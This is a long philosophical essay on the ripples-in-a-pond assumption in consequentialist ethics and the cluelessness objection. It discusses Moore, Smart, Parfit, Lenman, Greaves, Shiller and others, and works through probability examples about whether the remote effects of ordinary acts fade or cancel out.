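# The ripples-in-a-pond assumption and the cluelessness objection to consequentialism

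## The assumption in Moore and Smart

The ripples-in-a-pond assumption says that the difference an act makes to the value of the world shrinks over time, fast enough for the act's foreseeable effects to outweigh the unforeseeable ones. G. E. Moore suggested something like it in *Principia Ethica* in 1903, and the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart later added the image of a stone falling into a pond. Both were trying to make consequentialism usable by people who know very little about the future.

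Consequentialism is the view that the moral status of an act depends only on how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. Utilitarianism, which measures good by happiness or welfare, is the best-known version. Consequences count however far in the future they occur. If a doctor saves a child, they include everything the child and all the child's descendants go on to do. The doctor can foresee almost none of this. The cluelessness objection is that if all consequences count and most are unknown, no one can judge an act. How consequentialists answer this objection also matters for longtermism, the view that our best options are often those with the best effects on the far future. If the effects of nearly everything we do fade within a century or two, a longtermist has only a few unusual acts to recommend.

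The answer depends partly on what "better" means. One act is objectively better than another if its actual consequences are better, and subjectively better if its consequences have the higher expected value, given the agent's probabilities. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

Alastair Norcross (1990), in *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future*, gives an example in which the subjectively better choice can be objectively worse. A visitor to a dictatorship must choose whether a prisoner called Smith lives or dies. Two coin tosses, whose results the visitor will never learn, tie the fates of two more prisoners, Jones and Wilson, to the choice. Jones shares Smith's fate if Jones's coin lands heads and gets the opposite fate if it lands tails. Wilson's coin works the same way. If the visitor chooses life for Smith,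 there is a 1/4 chance that all three live, a 1/2 chance that two live and a 1/4 chance that only Smith does. The expected number of survivors is (1/4 × 3) + (1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 1) = 2. If the visitor chooses death, it is (1/4 × 0) + (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) = 1, so choosing life is subjectively better. But if both coins landed tails, choosing life is objectively worse, because it saves one person when choosing death would have saved two.

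Classic utilitarians held the objective view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists among their commitments the claim that rightness depends on actual consequences rather than foreseen or likely ones. On that view, what happens to an act's remote effects matters a great deal.

### Moore's postulate

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore held in *Principia Ethica* that "one ought to do x" means that x will produce the most good possible. To show that an act is a duty in this sense, Moore wrote, one would have to know every event the act will affect throughout an infinite future, the value of each, and the same for every possible alternative. Nobody knows this, so Moore accepted that we never have any reason to suppose that an action is our duty. The more modest task left for ethics is to show which of the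 few options likely to occur to somebody would turn out better than the others.

In section 93 Moore asked whether anyone can do even that. For all we know, doing one thing today instead of another changes the universe for ever, and if it does, the permanent difference belongs in the calculation. Our causal knowledge does not extend nearly that far. Moore observed that no one who thinks about effects rationally relies on a forecast of more than a few centuries, and that most of us are satisfied if we have secured a balance of good over some years, months or days. Anyone who chooses this way assumes that later effects will not, in general, reverse the balance of the earlier ones, which Moore called a "large postulate".

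Moore had already rejected the idea that we can do without the postulate by leaving out the far future because we know nothing about it. He said that if we are utterly ignorant of the far future, we have no justification for thinking it even probably right to choose the greater good within the period we can forecast. Later defenders of expected value say nearly the opposite.

So he looked for a fact about the world that would support the postulate. An event long after the choice has many causes besides the agent's act, and the later it occurs, the more it depends on circumstances that would have been the same whichever option the agent took. The act at first makes a prominent change in a narrow area, but after enough time only trifling changes remain, spread over a very wide one. On this picture, a fire that ruins a shop is a disaster for one family, but a century later it has left only some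 slight difference in who trades where across the city, while the city's fortunes depend on wars and harvests that would have come anyway.

Moore then added the premise that most things of great importance for good or evil are of the prominent kind. It follows that the late effects of either option are nearly indifferent, and any difference between them is very unlikely to outweigh an obvious difference in the immediate effects. He thought that in most cases the proverb is right and it will be all the same in a hundred years.

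The argument depends on the premise about value, and a utilitarian should be wary of it. If value is measured by adding up welfare, spreading an effect over more people does not make it smaller. A loss of one unit to each of a million people is a loss of a million units. Moore, by contrast, thought that the greatest goods were personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty, and that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He could perhaps say that trifling changes do not affect those goods. Someone who simply adds up welfare needs a further argument to show that the total effect shrinks.

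Moore did not think he had proved any of this. He wrote that the postulate may "perhaps" have some such justification and that there "may be a probability" that late effects become indifferent. Investigating how time neutralises an event's effects might show this, but he said in his summary of the chapter that the question had not yet received the investigation it requires. He concluded that without a proof we have no rational ground for calling one alternative even probably right and another wrong. Hilary Greaves reads him the same way in *Cluelessness*. She says Moore suggests that effects fade without strongly advocating it, and mostly insists that somebody must defend the postulate, in this way or another.

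Moore described the assumption as unproved, but he relied on it for the rest of the chapter. The chapter defends the familiar rules against murder and theft, and for industry and keeping promises, on the grounds that general obedience to them benefits society in the near term. Moore wanted individuals to stick to such rules even when breaking one looked beneficial, which takes a lot of confidence in the assumption.

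### Smart's pond

The ripples-in-a-pond image appears in Smart's half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). Smart's essay there revises his monograph *An outline of a system of utilitarian ethics* (1961), and a review titled *Utilitarianism, For and Against*, which went online in 2020, calls the revision slight. The image may therefore date from 1961, though Norcross and Greaves both quote it from the 1973 book.

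Smart used the image to answer a fairly narrow worry, that nobody can picture an infinite future. The worry arises because his method asks a benevolent person to picture the total situation, present and future, that each option would bring about, and to say which she prefers. Smart replied that the future is finite, because all sentient life on earth will eventually die out. He added that in practice we do not normally need to consider very remote consequences, since these approach zero rapidly, like the furthest ripples from a stone dropped in a pond.

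He then asks whether that is true. Suppose a couple are deciding whether to have a child, and that if they do, they will have a limitless line of happy descendants. The remote consequences of their choice do not seem to get smaller, at least if the couple are Adam and Eve, who would be choosing between the end of the human race and happiness that accumulates generation after generation.

The example of Adam and Eve is a counterexample to Smart's own simile, but he took it to show that a utilitarian does not always need effects to fade. If Adam and Eve have some reason to think that each generation will be more happy than not, they know which option is better, even though they cannot know the details. Usually, however, we do not know whether the remote consequences will be good or bad. Smart said that in such cases we cannot know what to do unless we can disregard those consequences.

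Smart thought we can often leave remote consequences out of account, and he used ordinary parents as an example. If "ecological forces" determine the future population of the world, and one couple has no remote descendants, other people will presumably have more than they otherwise would have. He added that there is no reason to suppose one couple's descendants would be happier or less happy than another's.

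The ecological point supplies the kind of mechanism that Moore's argument lacked. A ripple dies because its energy spreads out, whereas Smart's population returns to its earlier level, like water in a tank that refills when some is taken out. If food and land fix how many people are alive in the year 4000, a couple's decision today will not change the number. It may well change who those people are, however, and the mechanism does not prevent that. My descendants might live much better than yours would have, or one of them might start a war. Smart is right that we have no reason to expect either, but this is a point about our evidence and does not show that the difference is small. Later critics emphasized this gap, arguing that even trivial acts change which people come to exist.

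Smart made an exception for what he called "all or nothing" situations. Adam and Eve are in one, and so is anybody who could end human life. If the last people die, no other family can replace their descendants, so effects on the whole future still count. This exception is large enough that a longtermist who cares mainly about preventing human extinction could accept Smart's view of ordinary choices without giving up anything important. Moore's case against murder had a similar limit, since it held only if most of the human race would go on living. Whether killing everyone would be bad depends on whether human life is good on the whole, and he thought nobody had conclusively settled that. Smart's Adam and Eve need to answer the same question before they know what to do.

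Outside these cases, Smart thought, utilitarians need some version of the postulate for their theory to work. He admitted that he did not know how to prove it, "though it seems plausible enough". He also warned opponents of utilitarianism that the difficulty was not only a problem for utilitarians. W. D. Ross, the leading critic of Moore's kind of ethics, held that we have several basic duties, including keeping promises and doing good to others, and that any of them can give way to a weightier one. Smart said that if we reject the postulate, Ross's system will be "fatally affected" as well.

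"Fatally" may be too strong. A follower of Ross could limit the duty of beneficence to the good we can foresee, and would still have the duty to keep promises. But if the duty of beneficence depends on the total good an act does, the unknown part might be big enough to outweigh any promise, so the problem would affect the duty to keep promises too. Greaves sides with Smart, arguing that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. She counts Norcross among the many writers who appear to treat the problem as unique to consequentialism.

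### Three claims in one image

Ripples die away until the water is still, so the image, taken literally, means that the actual differences between the results of two acts shrink. Norcross reads Smart this way, and "the ripples assumption" will refer to this claim from here on. Greaves states it in terms of ΔV, the value of one act's consequences minus the value of the other's. In this version, the effects decay so quickly that the foreseeable ones contribute by far the largest part of ΔV.

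Whether an act's later effects can be ignored depends on how quickly they shrink. Suppose an act makes a difference of 10 units in its first year, and the difference halves each year after that. The effects after the first decade add up to only about 0.02 units, which is small enough to ignore. If the difference is instead 10 units in the first year, 10/2 in the second, 10/3 in the third and so on, it still shrinks towards zero, but the effects from year 11 to year 200 add up to more than those of the first ten years. If those later effects had the opposite sign, they could reverse the verdict on the act.

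The cancellation assumption is instead that an act's unforeseen effects stay large for ever, but the good and bad ones nearly cancel out. Smart adopted it without saying so. A few pages after the pond, he supposed that remote results "become negligible or such as to cancel one another out", as though it made no difference which. He also wrote, about physical indeterminism, that chance events are normally so numerous that they roughly cancel. The pond image doesn't fit this assumption, because the surface would stay rough for ever and only its average level would be unchanged.

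Effects may also persist without cancelling, but be beyond our power to predict. Suppose an act will make the year 3000 either 1,000 units better or 1,000 units worse than the alternative would, and the agent gives each a probability of one half. The expected difference is zero, although the actual difference is certain to be 1,000 units. Later writers speak of effects "washing out" when an act's expected difference shrinks with time because prediction gets worse. Smart's comment about my descendants and yours concerns unpredictable effects of this kind.

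The claims that remote effects shrink or cancel out are claims about the world. If either is generally true, an act's near effects are usually a good guide to whether it is objectively better. The claim that remote effects are unpredictable can at most support judgements about which act is subjectively better. Moore defined duty by actual results and did not accept ignorance as a substitute for knowledge, so he needed one of the stronger claims. Smart did not, because elsewhere in the essay he reserved "right" for the act that in fact produces the best results and "rational" for the one likely to produce them on the agent's evidence. In these terms, a man who pulled a stranger out of a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938, and found that he had saved Hitler, did the wrong thing from a good motive. Smart could have given up the ripples-in-a-pond assumption and defended only the rationality of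 acting on foreseeable effects. That defence would work only if having no more reason to expect good than harm entitles us to treat them as equally probable, which the philosopher James Lenman would later deny.

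## Whether the effects of an act fade

The strongest case against the ripples assumption comes from the biology of conception. Derek Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, pointed out that if a couple had conceived a few seconds earlier or later, a different sperm would almost certainly have reached the egg. Philosophers disagree about whether the resulting child would be a different person, so Parfit relied on the safer claim that if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did, you would never have existed. Many acts that seem unrelated to children are therefore identity-affecting, meaning they change who will later exist. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit gave the example of the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions.

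Unlike the ripples in Smart's analogy, these effects grow over time. Parfit argued that if a country chooses one economic policy over another, people will increasingly marry different partners and conceive at different times. The proportion of people who owe their existence to the choice will, "like ripples in a pool, steadily grow". After a century or two, probably nobody living there would have been born if the country had chosen the other policy. Parfit asked how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if railways and cars had never been invented.

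### From a delay to a different history

Greaves extends the point to acts as small as helping an old lady across the road. If she stops to do this on her way home, the timing of both their movements changes slightly for the rest of the day, so they hold up some people and let others pass sooner. Those people affect others in turn. Some of them are going to conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is enough to change which child they conceive.

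MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) write in *The paralysis argument* that a typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm, and they think a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which one fertilises the egg. They do not claim that every drive to the supermarket changes a conception. If people have one child each on average over an 80-year life, there is one conception for about every 29,000 days lived, so an act must disturb roughly that many person-days before we should expect it to change one. (MacAskill and Mogensen give 700,000, which seems to be the number of hours in such a life.) But a small change to someone's Tuesday usually changes their Wednesday too. If the disturbance lasts for a person's whole life, disturbing one person is enough, on average, to change one conception.

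The new child then does things that the other child would not have done. Greaves counts all of these differences, including the later conceptions they alter, as effects of helping the old lady, and she thinks that many of them matter more than the help did. MacAskill and Mogensen cite figures that an American motorist has three or four road accidents in a lifetime and that three in every 1,000 accidents are fatal, so about one in every hundred extra drivers will be in a fatal crash. The drivers who would have existed otherwise would also have had crashes, so the act both causes and prevents deaths, and both totals grow. Even if the number of changed people only doubled with each generation, it would grow from one person to eight billion in 33 generations.

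Lenman's example works back from a known disaster. In about 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit named Richard raids a village and kills everyone except a pregnant woman named Angie, whom he spares on a whim. We are to suppose that Angie is an ancestor of Hitler, so Hitler's victims are also victims of Richard's mercy. In *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, Derek Shiller points out that this ancestry would be no great coincidence. Hitler's family tree has about 2¹⁰⁰ places in Angie's generation, vastly more than the number of people then alive, so the same people must each fill many places. Most people of that time who have any twentieth-century descendants are ancestors of Hitler.

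It is more doubtful that different people would lead to a different history. A handout on Lenman from MIT OpenCourseWare suggests that Hitler's birth may not have been necessary for the Holocaust. If the politics of the time would have brought someone similar to power anyway, sparing Angie made little difference beyond who the dictator was. MacAskill and Mogensen, who accept the identity argument, call chaos theory a red herring here, partly because chaotic systems can be disorderly in their details but orderly on the large scale. For example, a butterfly may change the date of a storm in Bangladesh without making the country stormier overall.

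But Greaves's argument needs much less than Lenman's story does, only that the later differences outweigh the good of helping one old lady across the road. Suppose that wars and governments would be the same whoever was born, and that each person's welfare still varies independently, with a standard deviation of one unit. Two different populations of eight billion would then typically differ in total welfare by about 100,000 units. To avoid this, the same amounts of happiness would have to exist whoever was born, with only the recipients changing. That may be true of the happiness people get from a scarce house by the sea, but it's hard to believe of bad backs, happy marriages or a cheerful temperament.

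Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, objects that it is arbitrary to call helping the old lady "the" cause of a child's existence, because countless other details also had to be just right. This is a fair point about blame, but it doesn't support the ripples assumption, because a consequentialist compares what happens if Greaves helps with what happens if she doesn't, and the child exists in only one of these cases.

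### Whether the effects cancel out

Someone who accepts all this can still appeal to the cancellation assumption, which Greaves tests with the theory of random walks. In the simplest random walk, a walker starts at zero and repeatedly moves one unit up or down. Each step is independent of the others and equally likely to go either way. The steps partly cancel, but the walker's expected distance from zero grows in proportion to the square root of the number of steps.

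Suppose that helping the old lady has a direct benefit of 1 and also has 10,000 independent later effects, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average size of the net later effect is √(2 × 10,000/π), or about 80. The later effects cancel exactly in about 0.8% of cases. They outweigh the direct benefit if they add up to −2 or less (an even number of these effects cannot add up to −1). By symmetry, this happens in half of the remaining cases, or about 49.6% of all cases.

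The cancellation assumption probably sounds plausible because the average effect does tend to zero as the number of effects grows. A net effect of 80 across 10,000 effects averages less than 0.01 per effect, and with a million effects the average is smaller still. But consequentialists add effects up, and the typical total for a million effects is about 800.

Greaves mentions two philosophers who disagree with her. Dale Dorsey finds cancellation plausible, though without evidence, and Tyler Cowen thinks it answers the objection at least for "big" acts. Cowen would be right if remote effects were few enough. 10,000 remote effects of one unit each would almost certainly not outweigh a direct benefit of 1,000, but ten billion of them would be almost as likely to outweigh it as 10,000 were to outweigh the old lady's benefit of 1.

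The random walk model assumes that every effect is the same size, so it can't be used against someone who thinks that effects shrink. If each step were half as long as the one before, the walker would never get more than two units from zero. The model also assumes that effects are independent, which real effects are not, since the things a person does are related. If good effects tend to lead to more good effects, the total will usually be larger than in the model. If each harm tends to prompt a compensating benefit, the total will be smaller, and if +1 and −1 strictly alternate, the walker never gets more than one unit from zero.

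So a defender of cancellation needs to find something that offsets an act's later effects. Smart's "ecological forces" might offset effects on the size of the population, but not on everything else of value, and the offset would have to be nearly exact. Greaves concludes that without such an offset, unforeseen effects reverse the verdict based on foreseeable ones about half the time, and we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act is objectively better than another.

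### Shiller's argument from chance

Greaves assumes determinism and says that dropping the assumption would not matter in the end. Lenman also sets chance aside, because he thinks it would only make things harder for consequentialists. Shiller thinks the chance they leave out is what makes effects fade.

In a chancy world, the present leaves many futures open, so Richard is choosing between two enormous sets of possible histories, rather than between one history with Hitler and one without him. Very few of the histories in which he spares Angie contain Hitler, because so many later conceptions would have to go exactly one way. Shiller compares this to shuffling a pack of cards. If you put the three of diamonds on top and then shuffle fairly, it is no more likely than any other card to end up on top. The centuries between Richard and Hitler may work like the shuffle. Sparing Angie makes Hitler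 himself possible, since he had to descend from her, but it may hardly change the probability that somebody like him comes to power.

Shiller measures such changes with what he calls a probability shift. He divides the possible futures into categories that do not overlap, adds up the absolute changes the act makes to their probabilities, and halves the total. For example, a coin toss with a 60% chance of heads has a shift of (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1 compared with a fair toss. Shiller would call the effects of buying a certain cereal massive if the purchase produced a shift of 0.02 between genocide and no genocide in the next century, but not if the shift were 10⁻²⁰.

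His argument for fading has three premises:

1. Large random samples from the same population closely resemble the population, and therefore one another.
2. The futures that a routine identity-affecting act leaves open are distributed as if someone had drawn them at random from all the futures that were open before.
3. If chance events are common, each act leaves open a very large number of futures.

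If all three are true, any two routine acts leave open nearly the same mix of good and bad futures.

The claim about samples is ordinary statistics. The claim about numbers depends on there being far more possible futures than levels of value, and Shiller estimates both. He rates each second of an eighty-year life on a scale from −2,000 to 2,000, which gives about 10¹³ possible totals for a life and about 10³¹ for a population of a quintillion. One fair shuffle of a pack of cards has about 10⁶⁷ possible results. If each result leads to a different future, there are already some 10³⁶ futures for every level of value. The chromosomes of the 130 million children born in a year could combine in about 10 to the power of 1.8 billion ways. Shiller's numbers are rough, but the gap between them is so large that this hardly matters, provided that events like these really are matters of chance.

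The premise that the futures resemble a random sample is the weakest. Shiller claims only that the selection is as unbiased as a random draw, not that it is literally random. Picking people whose social security numbers appear early in the digits of pi would likewise give a fair sample of political opinion. He argues that an act takes effect through coincidences with everything else going on, like one die knocking against others in a cup. A bias would also have to persist across histories that have little in common. For Richard's mercy to make a genocidal dictator more likely, its possible effects would have to tend toward that outcome in 735, 951 and 1429, both if Christianity flourishes and if Manichaeanism replaces it in Europe. Angie's descendants would have to be unusual people, and nothing suggests that they would be.

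Shiller adds that every event between the act and the far future can also change the course of history. He illustrates this with two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. You start with either coin. After each toss, you keep the same coin if it landed the way it is biased and switch to the other if it didn't. The hundredth toss matches the first coin's bias only about 51% of the time. Starting with one coin rather than the other changes the probability of heads on that toss by about 0.017 (Shiller says less than 0.01, which is correct only if the comparison is with a fair toss). After 1,000 tosses, the difference is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸.

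The result depends on the game never ending. If five heads in a row ended it in safety and five tails in a row ended it in disaster, the starting coin would settle the outcome at least nine times in ten, however long we waited. Human extinction would be an ending of this kind, and so might a government that nobody could ever remove. Shiller accepts that some special acts have lasting effects, but he says that routine acts have no irreversible effects we can foresee, and seldom turn out to have had any. Lenman could agree that we can't foresee such effects. But if a war might end civilization within the next eighty years, and who starts it depends on who is born, the effects of an act may not have time to fade.

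A tiny shift in probability may also matter if enough is at stake. David Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, reports estimates of the expected number of future lives ranging from 10¹³ to 10⁵⁵. A shift of 10⁻²⁰ in the probability that these people exist is worth a ten-millionth of a life at the low end and 10³⁵ lives at the high end.

Shiller has an answer if the futures really are like independent random draws, because chance differences between samples shrink with the square root of the sample's size. With 10 to the power of 1.8 billion equally likely futures, the shift would be around 10 to the power of minus 900 million, which is negligible even with 10⁵⁵ lives at stake. But a bias that all the futures share does not shrink as the sample grows. Suppose sparing Angie raised the probability of eventual extinction by 10⁻³⁰. The expected loss would be 10²⁵ lives, yet no historian could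 detect the change, and Shiller's considerations are much too rough to exclude it. He has made a good case that routine acts barely change the chances of the things historians write about. His further conclusion, that the changes are too small to be worth worrying about, requires a much more exact version of the sampling premise or a future with fewer lives at stake.

Even if Shiller is right, only the difference an act makes to the chances of later events fades. The history that actually follows may still look nothing like the one that would have followed the other act. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that there is any such other history. He thinks it is a joke to claim that the next coin toss would have landed heads if you had gone to the pub instead of helping the old lady, and equally a joke to deny it. The same goes for claims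 about who would have been born. He thinks this holds even under determinism, because "going to the pub" covers many slightly different acts with very different results. Chances are steadier, just as thousands of balls dropped on a board of pegs reliably form a bell shape even though nobody can predict where any one ball will land. If Hájek is right, we can compare only chances, and Shiller has defended as much of Moore's postulate as makes sense. If there is a definite history for each act, the identity argument still stands against the ripples assumption. Shiller says it is unclear whether any events are truly chancy.

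### Evidence from history

Thorstad looks to the measurements of historians and economists for evidence that effects fade. He argues against longtermism that most options show "rapid diminution", meaning that the probability of a long-term impact falls quickly as the size of the impact increases. The speed matters because, if an impact ten times as large is always one tenth as likely, each tenfold increase in size adds as much to the expected value as the last, and the total can become astronomical. If impacts instead follow a normal curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation worth ten lives, the probability of an impact worth more than fifty lives is below one in a million, and enormous impacts add practically nothing. Thorstad offers the normal curve as an illustration and does not claim that it always fits.

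Thorstad's evidence that the fall is usually rapid comes from persistence studies, which look for lasting effects of past events. He cites work by Davis and Weinstein on the American bombing of Japan and by Miguel and Roland on the American bombing of Vietnam. Half a century later, the most and least affected areas showed no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption, though the bombing was heavy enough that we might expect the worst-hit areas to be poorer and emptier for generations. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were back to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

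Researchers have found some effects that may have lasted much longer. The introduction of the plough may have increased the division of labour between men and women, the African slave trade may have reduced trust and income in the regions it hit hardest, and the Catholic Church may have spread some of the psychological traits typical of Western societies. Thorstad replies that such findings are few and that many are disputed. Most also involve short-term effects of comparable importance. The slave trade, for instance, killed and enslaved millions of people, so judging it hardly requires knowing its effects on later incomes.

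This is better evidence than Moore or Smart had, but it concerns a particular kind of effect. The bombing studies compare one area with another, so they would miss anything that changed the whole country, such as the outcome of the war. Thorstad says explicitly that he doesn't deny such effects. A city can also regain its population with different people in it. Hiroshima's recovery fits Smart's idea that numbers return to their earlier level, but it isn't evidence of what the new inhabitants' great-grandchildren will do. Thorstad concedes that even mundane acts may change who exists, and he cites Shiller's argument that this need not change the value of the future. His historical evidence therefore can't replace that argument.

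Fifty years is also very short compared with the future that longtermists have in mind. Most measurable damage disappears within decades, which is some reason to expect the rest to disappear later. But a study of cities cannot rule out rare effects that last for a million years, and these could account for most of the expected value. Thorstad allows for exceptions. One may be the Space Guard Survey, a set of American projects that has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. He supposes that such an asteroid hits the Earth once in 6,000 centuries and that an undetected one would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. If a century's warning removed that risk entirely, the survey would reduce the probability of extinction by about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. With 10¹³ future lives at stake, that is about 1,700 lives saved in expectation,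 at about $42,000 each. (Thorstad's figure of $7 per life seems to leave out the probability of an impact.) The best charities now offer better value, at several thousand dollars per life, but on the highest estimate of future lives the survey's cost per life falls to a tiny fraction of a penny.

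## Lenman's objection and the reply from expected value

If the remote effects of ordinary acts neither fade nor cancel out, Moore's postulate has no support, and anyone who judges acts by their actual results is in trouble. James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that the trouble is bad enough to refute consequentialism. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, his argument has nine steps, which come to this:

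1. Identity-affecting acts, and the acts that lead to them, usually have massive effects that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the most important acts are plainly identity-affecting, and a very large number of trivial acts lead to identity-affecting ones.
3. So the foreseeable consequences of all these acts are a drop in the ocean of their actual consequences.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
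5. So if consequentialism is true, we can hardly ever tell whether we are acting rightly.
6. Hitler's starting the Holocaust was identity-affecting on an enormous scale.
7. So if consequentialism is true, we can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly.
8. But we can tell.
9. So consequentialism is false.

The steps about Hitler reverse the story of Richard and Angie. Richard's mercy had a terrible effect that he could not foresee, and for all we know the Holocaust prevented something even worse. It changed who was born afterwards across much of the world, and someone who would otherwise have been born might have started a nuclear war. There is no reason to believe this. But Moore thought that if we are utterly ignorant of the far future, we cannot call any act even probably wrong, and on that view we could not condemn Hitler until we had ruled out this possibility.

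One way to block the argument is to count fewer things as consequences. We don't normally say that a shop caused a stabbing by selling a steak knife, because the customer's choice came in between. If consequences include only effects caused in this everyday sense, Hitler's crimes are not consequences of Richard's mercy. But MIT OpenCourseWare points out that our reason to relieve a famine seems the same whether a corrupt government or a drought caused it. A consequentialist who ignored harms because other people's choices led to them would give up much of the theory's appeal.

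Most defenders instead reject step 4 and judge acts by their expected value. Hitler is then an easy case, provided that remote effects don't change the calculation. On the evidence available in 1941, millions of deaths were almost certain, and nobody had any reason to expect a compensating benefit centuries later.

### Norcross's prisoners

Norcross had given this reply ten years before Lenman's paper. He saw no good reason to believe the ripples assumption and did not think consequentialists needed it. In the simplest version of his example, the visitor decides only whether Smith lives, and a coin flip determines how Jones's fate depends on that decision. Choosing life saves Smith for certain and Jones with probability 1/2, so the expected number of survivors is 1.5. Choosing death reduces it to 0.5. In this version, choosing life cannot turn out worse than choosing death. It can when Wilson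 and a second coin are added, but the expected advantage is still one life.

Norcross next supposes that the lives of seven million other prisoners depend on the choice. If a separate coin toss decides each of their fates, the expected number of survivors is 3,500,001 with the choice of life for Smith and 3,500,000 without it. The actual difference among the seven million will typically be about 2,100 lives, in either direction, so choosing life for Smith has only a 50.015% chance of saving more people overall. Norcross thinks the choice is still as clear as it was with two prisoners.

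He took the number from Bernard Williams, who complained in his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* that a consequentialist will have something to say even about the difference between massacring seven million people and massacring seven million and one. Norcross accepts this, since if one more murder made no moral difference, an Allied soldier arriving at Auschwitz would have no moral reason to prevent the last murder.

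The example makes a good case that Smith's life matters as much as ever, however many other lives are at stake. It is less convincing about our ignorance of the future, because a fair coin has a known chance of landing heads, while the chance that helping an old lady leads to a dictator is unknown. Norcross admits that his example does not exactly model our situation and says a more complicated one could be devised. But the difficulty is that he goes from having no more reason to expect harm than good to treating them as equally probable, and Lenman denies that we are entitled to do this.

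### The principle of indifference

The principle of indifference would entitle us to do this. It gives equal probability to possibilities when the evidence favors none of them over the others. Greaves shows how it removes remote effects from the calculation. Perhaps a murderous dictator will exist in the 22nd century only if I help the old lady. Perhaps the dictator will exist only if I don't. If each possibility has probability p and the dictator would do an amount of harm D, the first subtracts pD from the expected advantage of helping and the second adds it back. If every unforeseeable effect cancels in this way, only the foreseeable effects are left.

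Fred Feldman argued that appealing to expected value makes our ignorance worse, because we would have to estimate the total expected value of each act. Greaves replies that we need to know only the difference between the acts' expected values. If two jars contain the same unknown number of coins and you add a coin to one of them, you know which contains more.

The probabilities do have to be very nearly equal, though, and a rough feeling that they are about even isn't enough to show that. Suppose you can save one life now, and the remote effects of doing so will make the world either a billion lives better or a billion lives worse. If the probability that they make it better is one billionth below 1/2, the expected remote loss is two lives, and you should let the person die.

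Lenman's complaint is that the principle gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. In Greaves's example, I am about to take a book from my shelf, and you know only that each book has a cover of a single colour. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the probability of red is 1/2. If they are ten colours, it is 1/10. Neither list is uniquely correct, and there is no settled answer to whether turquoise is a colour of its own or a kind of blue. The same problem arises with continuous quantities. Suppose you know only that a car took between one and two minutes to travel a mile, so its average speed was between 30 and 60 miles per hour. If all speeds in that range are equally likely, the probability that it averaged at least 45 is 1/2. If all times are equally likely, it is 1/3. Greaves acknowledges a widespread consensus among philosophers that the principle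 should be rejected.

She thinks they reject too much. The paradoxes refute only the unrestricted principle, and almost any true principle is a special case of a more general false one. If all you know about a coin is that someone is about to toss it, a probability of 0.9 for heads would be arbitrary. She adds that medical statistics usually start from a "flat" prior, which treats the possibilities alike before the data come in, so anyone who rejected all indifference reasoning would have no grounds for trusting a doctor's interpretation of a test. That claim is too strong, because a doctor can often start from how common a disease is, and with enough data the choice of prior matters little.

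Greaves's argument about the old lady is better. Every story in which helping leads to a dictator has an exact counterpart, equally plausible, in which not helping does. This pairing also avoids the partition problem, though Greaves doesn't put it this way. However finely you divide the story about helping, each version has its own counterpart with the two acts swapped. The colours of books can't be paired like this. Greaves admits that she cannot state in general which restricted version of the principle is true, and Hájek is sceptical of her use of it even here, though he leaves his reasons to another manuscript. Still, I don't need a general theory to see that it would be unreasonable to give one story a probability of 90% and its exact counterpart 10%.

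Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness and does not think they threaten consequentialism. She is much less confident about complex cluelessness, where the reasons on the two sides are specific and unlike each other.

Some consequentialists would prefer to do without the principle. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply to Lenman on the Effective Altruism Forum, Richard Yetter Chappell says that the possibility that a child you could save might be an ancestor of a future Hitler is no reason to change your estimate, unless someone can show that saving the child makes such a person more likely. He therefore does not think he needs to commit himself to any principle of indifference.

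Chappell is right that idle speculation shouldn't change our minds. But expected value is a sum over all possible outcomes, so leaving out the remote ones gives the same total as assuming that they balance. Someone could agree that she has no evidence either way and still be 90% confident that saving the child will lead to a genocide. Chappell needs to explain her mistake, and the obvious explanation is that she should have treated the two possibilities alike. He later added Greaves's answer to his post and called it the stronger response.

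### The size of the drop

Lenman has another objection, which applies even if we set aside his dispute about probabilities. He says the known benefit of saving a life is a drop in the ocean compared with the astronomical unknown effects, so a consequentialist's reason to save it must be extremely weak. Chappell replies that what matters is "the size of the drop, not the size of the ocean", because one life is worth as much when a billion others are at stake as when none are.

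The disagreement is about how to measure the strength of a reason. Lenman would be right if the measure were how much an act raises our chance of doing what is objectively better. In Norcross's largest case, choosing life for Smith raises that chance only from 50% to 50.015%. But Chappell argues that this is a bad measure, drawing on Frank Jackson, a philosopher who defended a consequentialism based on expected value. Suppose a doctor has one drug that will relieve most of a patient's rash, and two others. One of those two would cure the rash completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. Any sensible doctor would prescribe the first drug, even though it is certain not to be the best choice.

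Chappell says that even if actual value is what ultimately matters, we should care about expected value because it is the best we can do with our information, and no other method we could actually follow can be expected to do better over enough similar decisions. The random walk shows how many decisions that might take. When helping the old lady has 10,000 remote effects, a single act of help has only slightly more than a 50% chance of improving the world. If people perform 10,000 such acts, and each act's effects are independent of the others', the probability that the acts together improve the world is about 84%. With 40,000 acts, it is about 98%.

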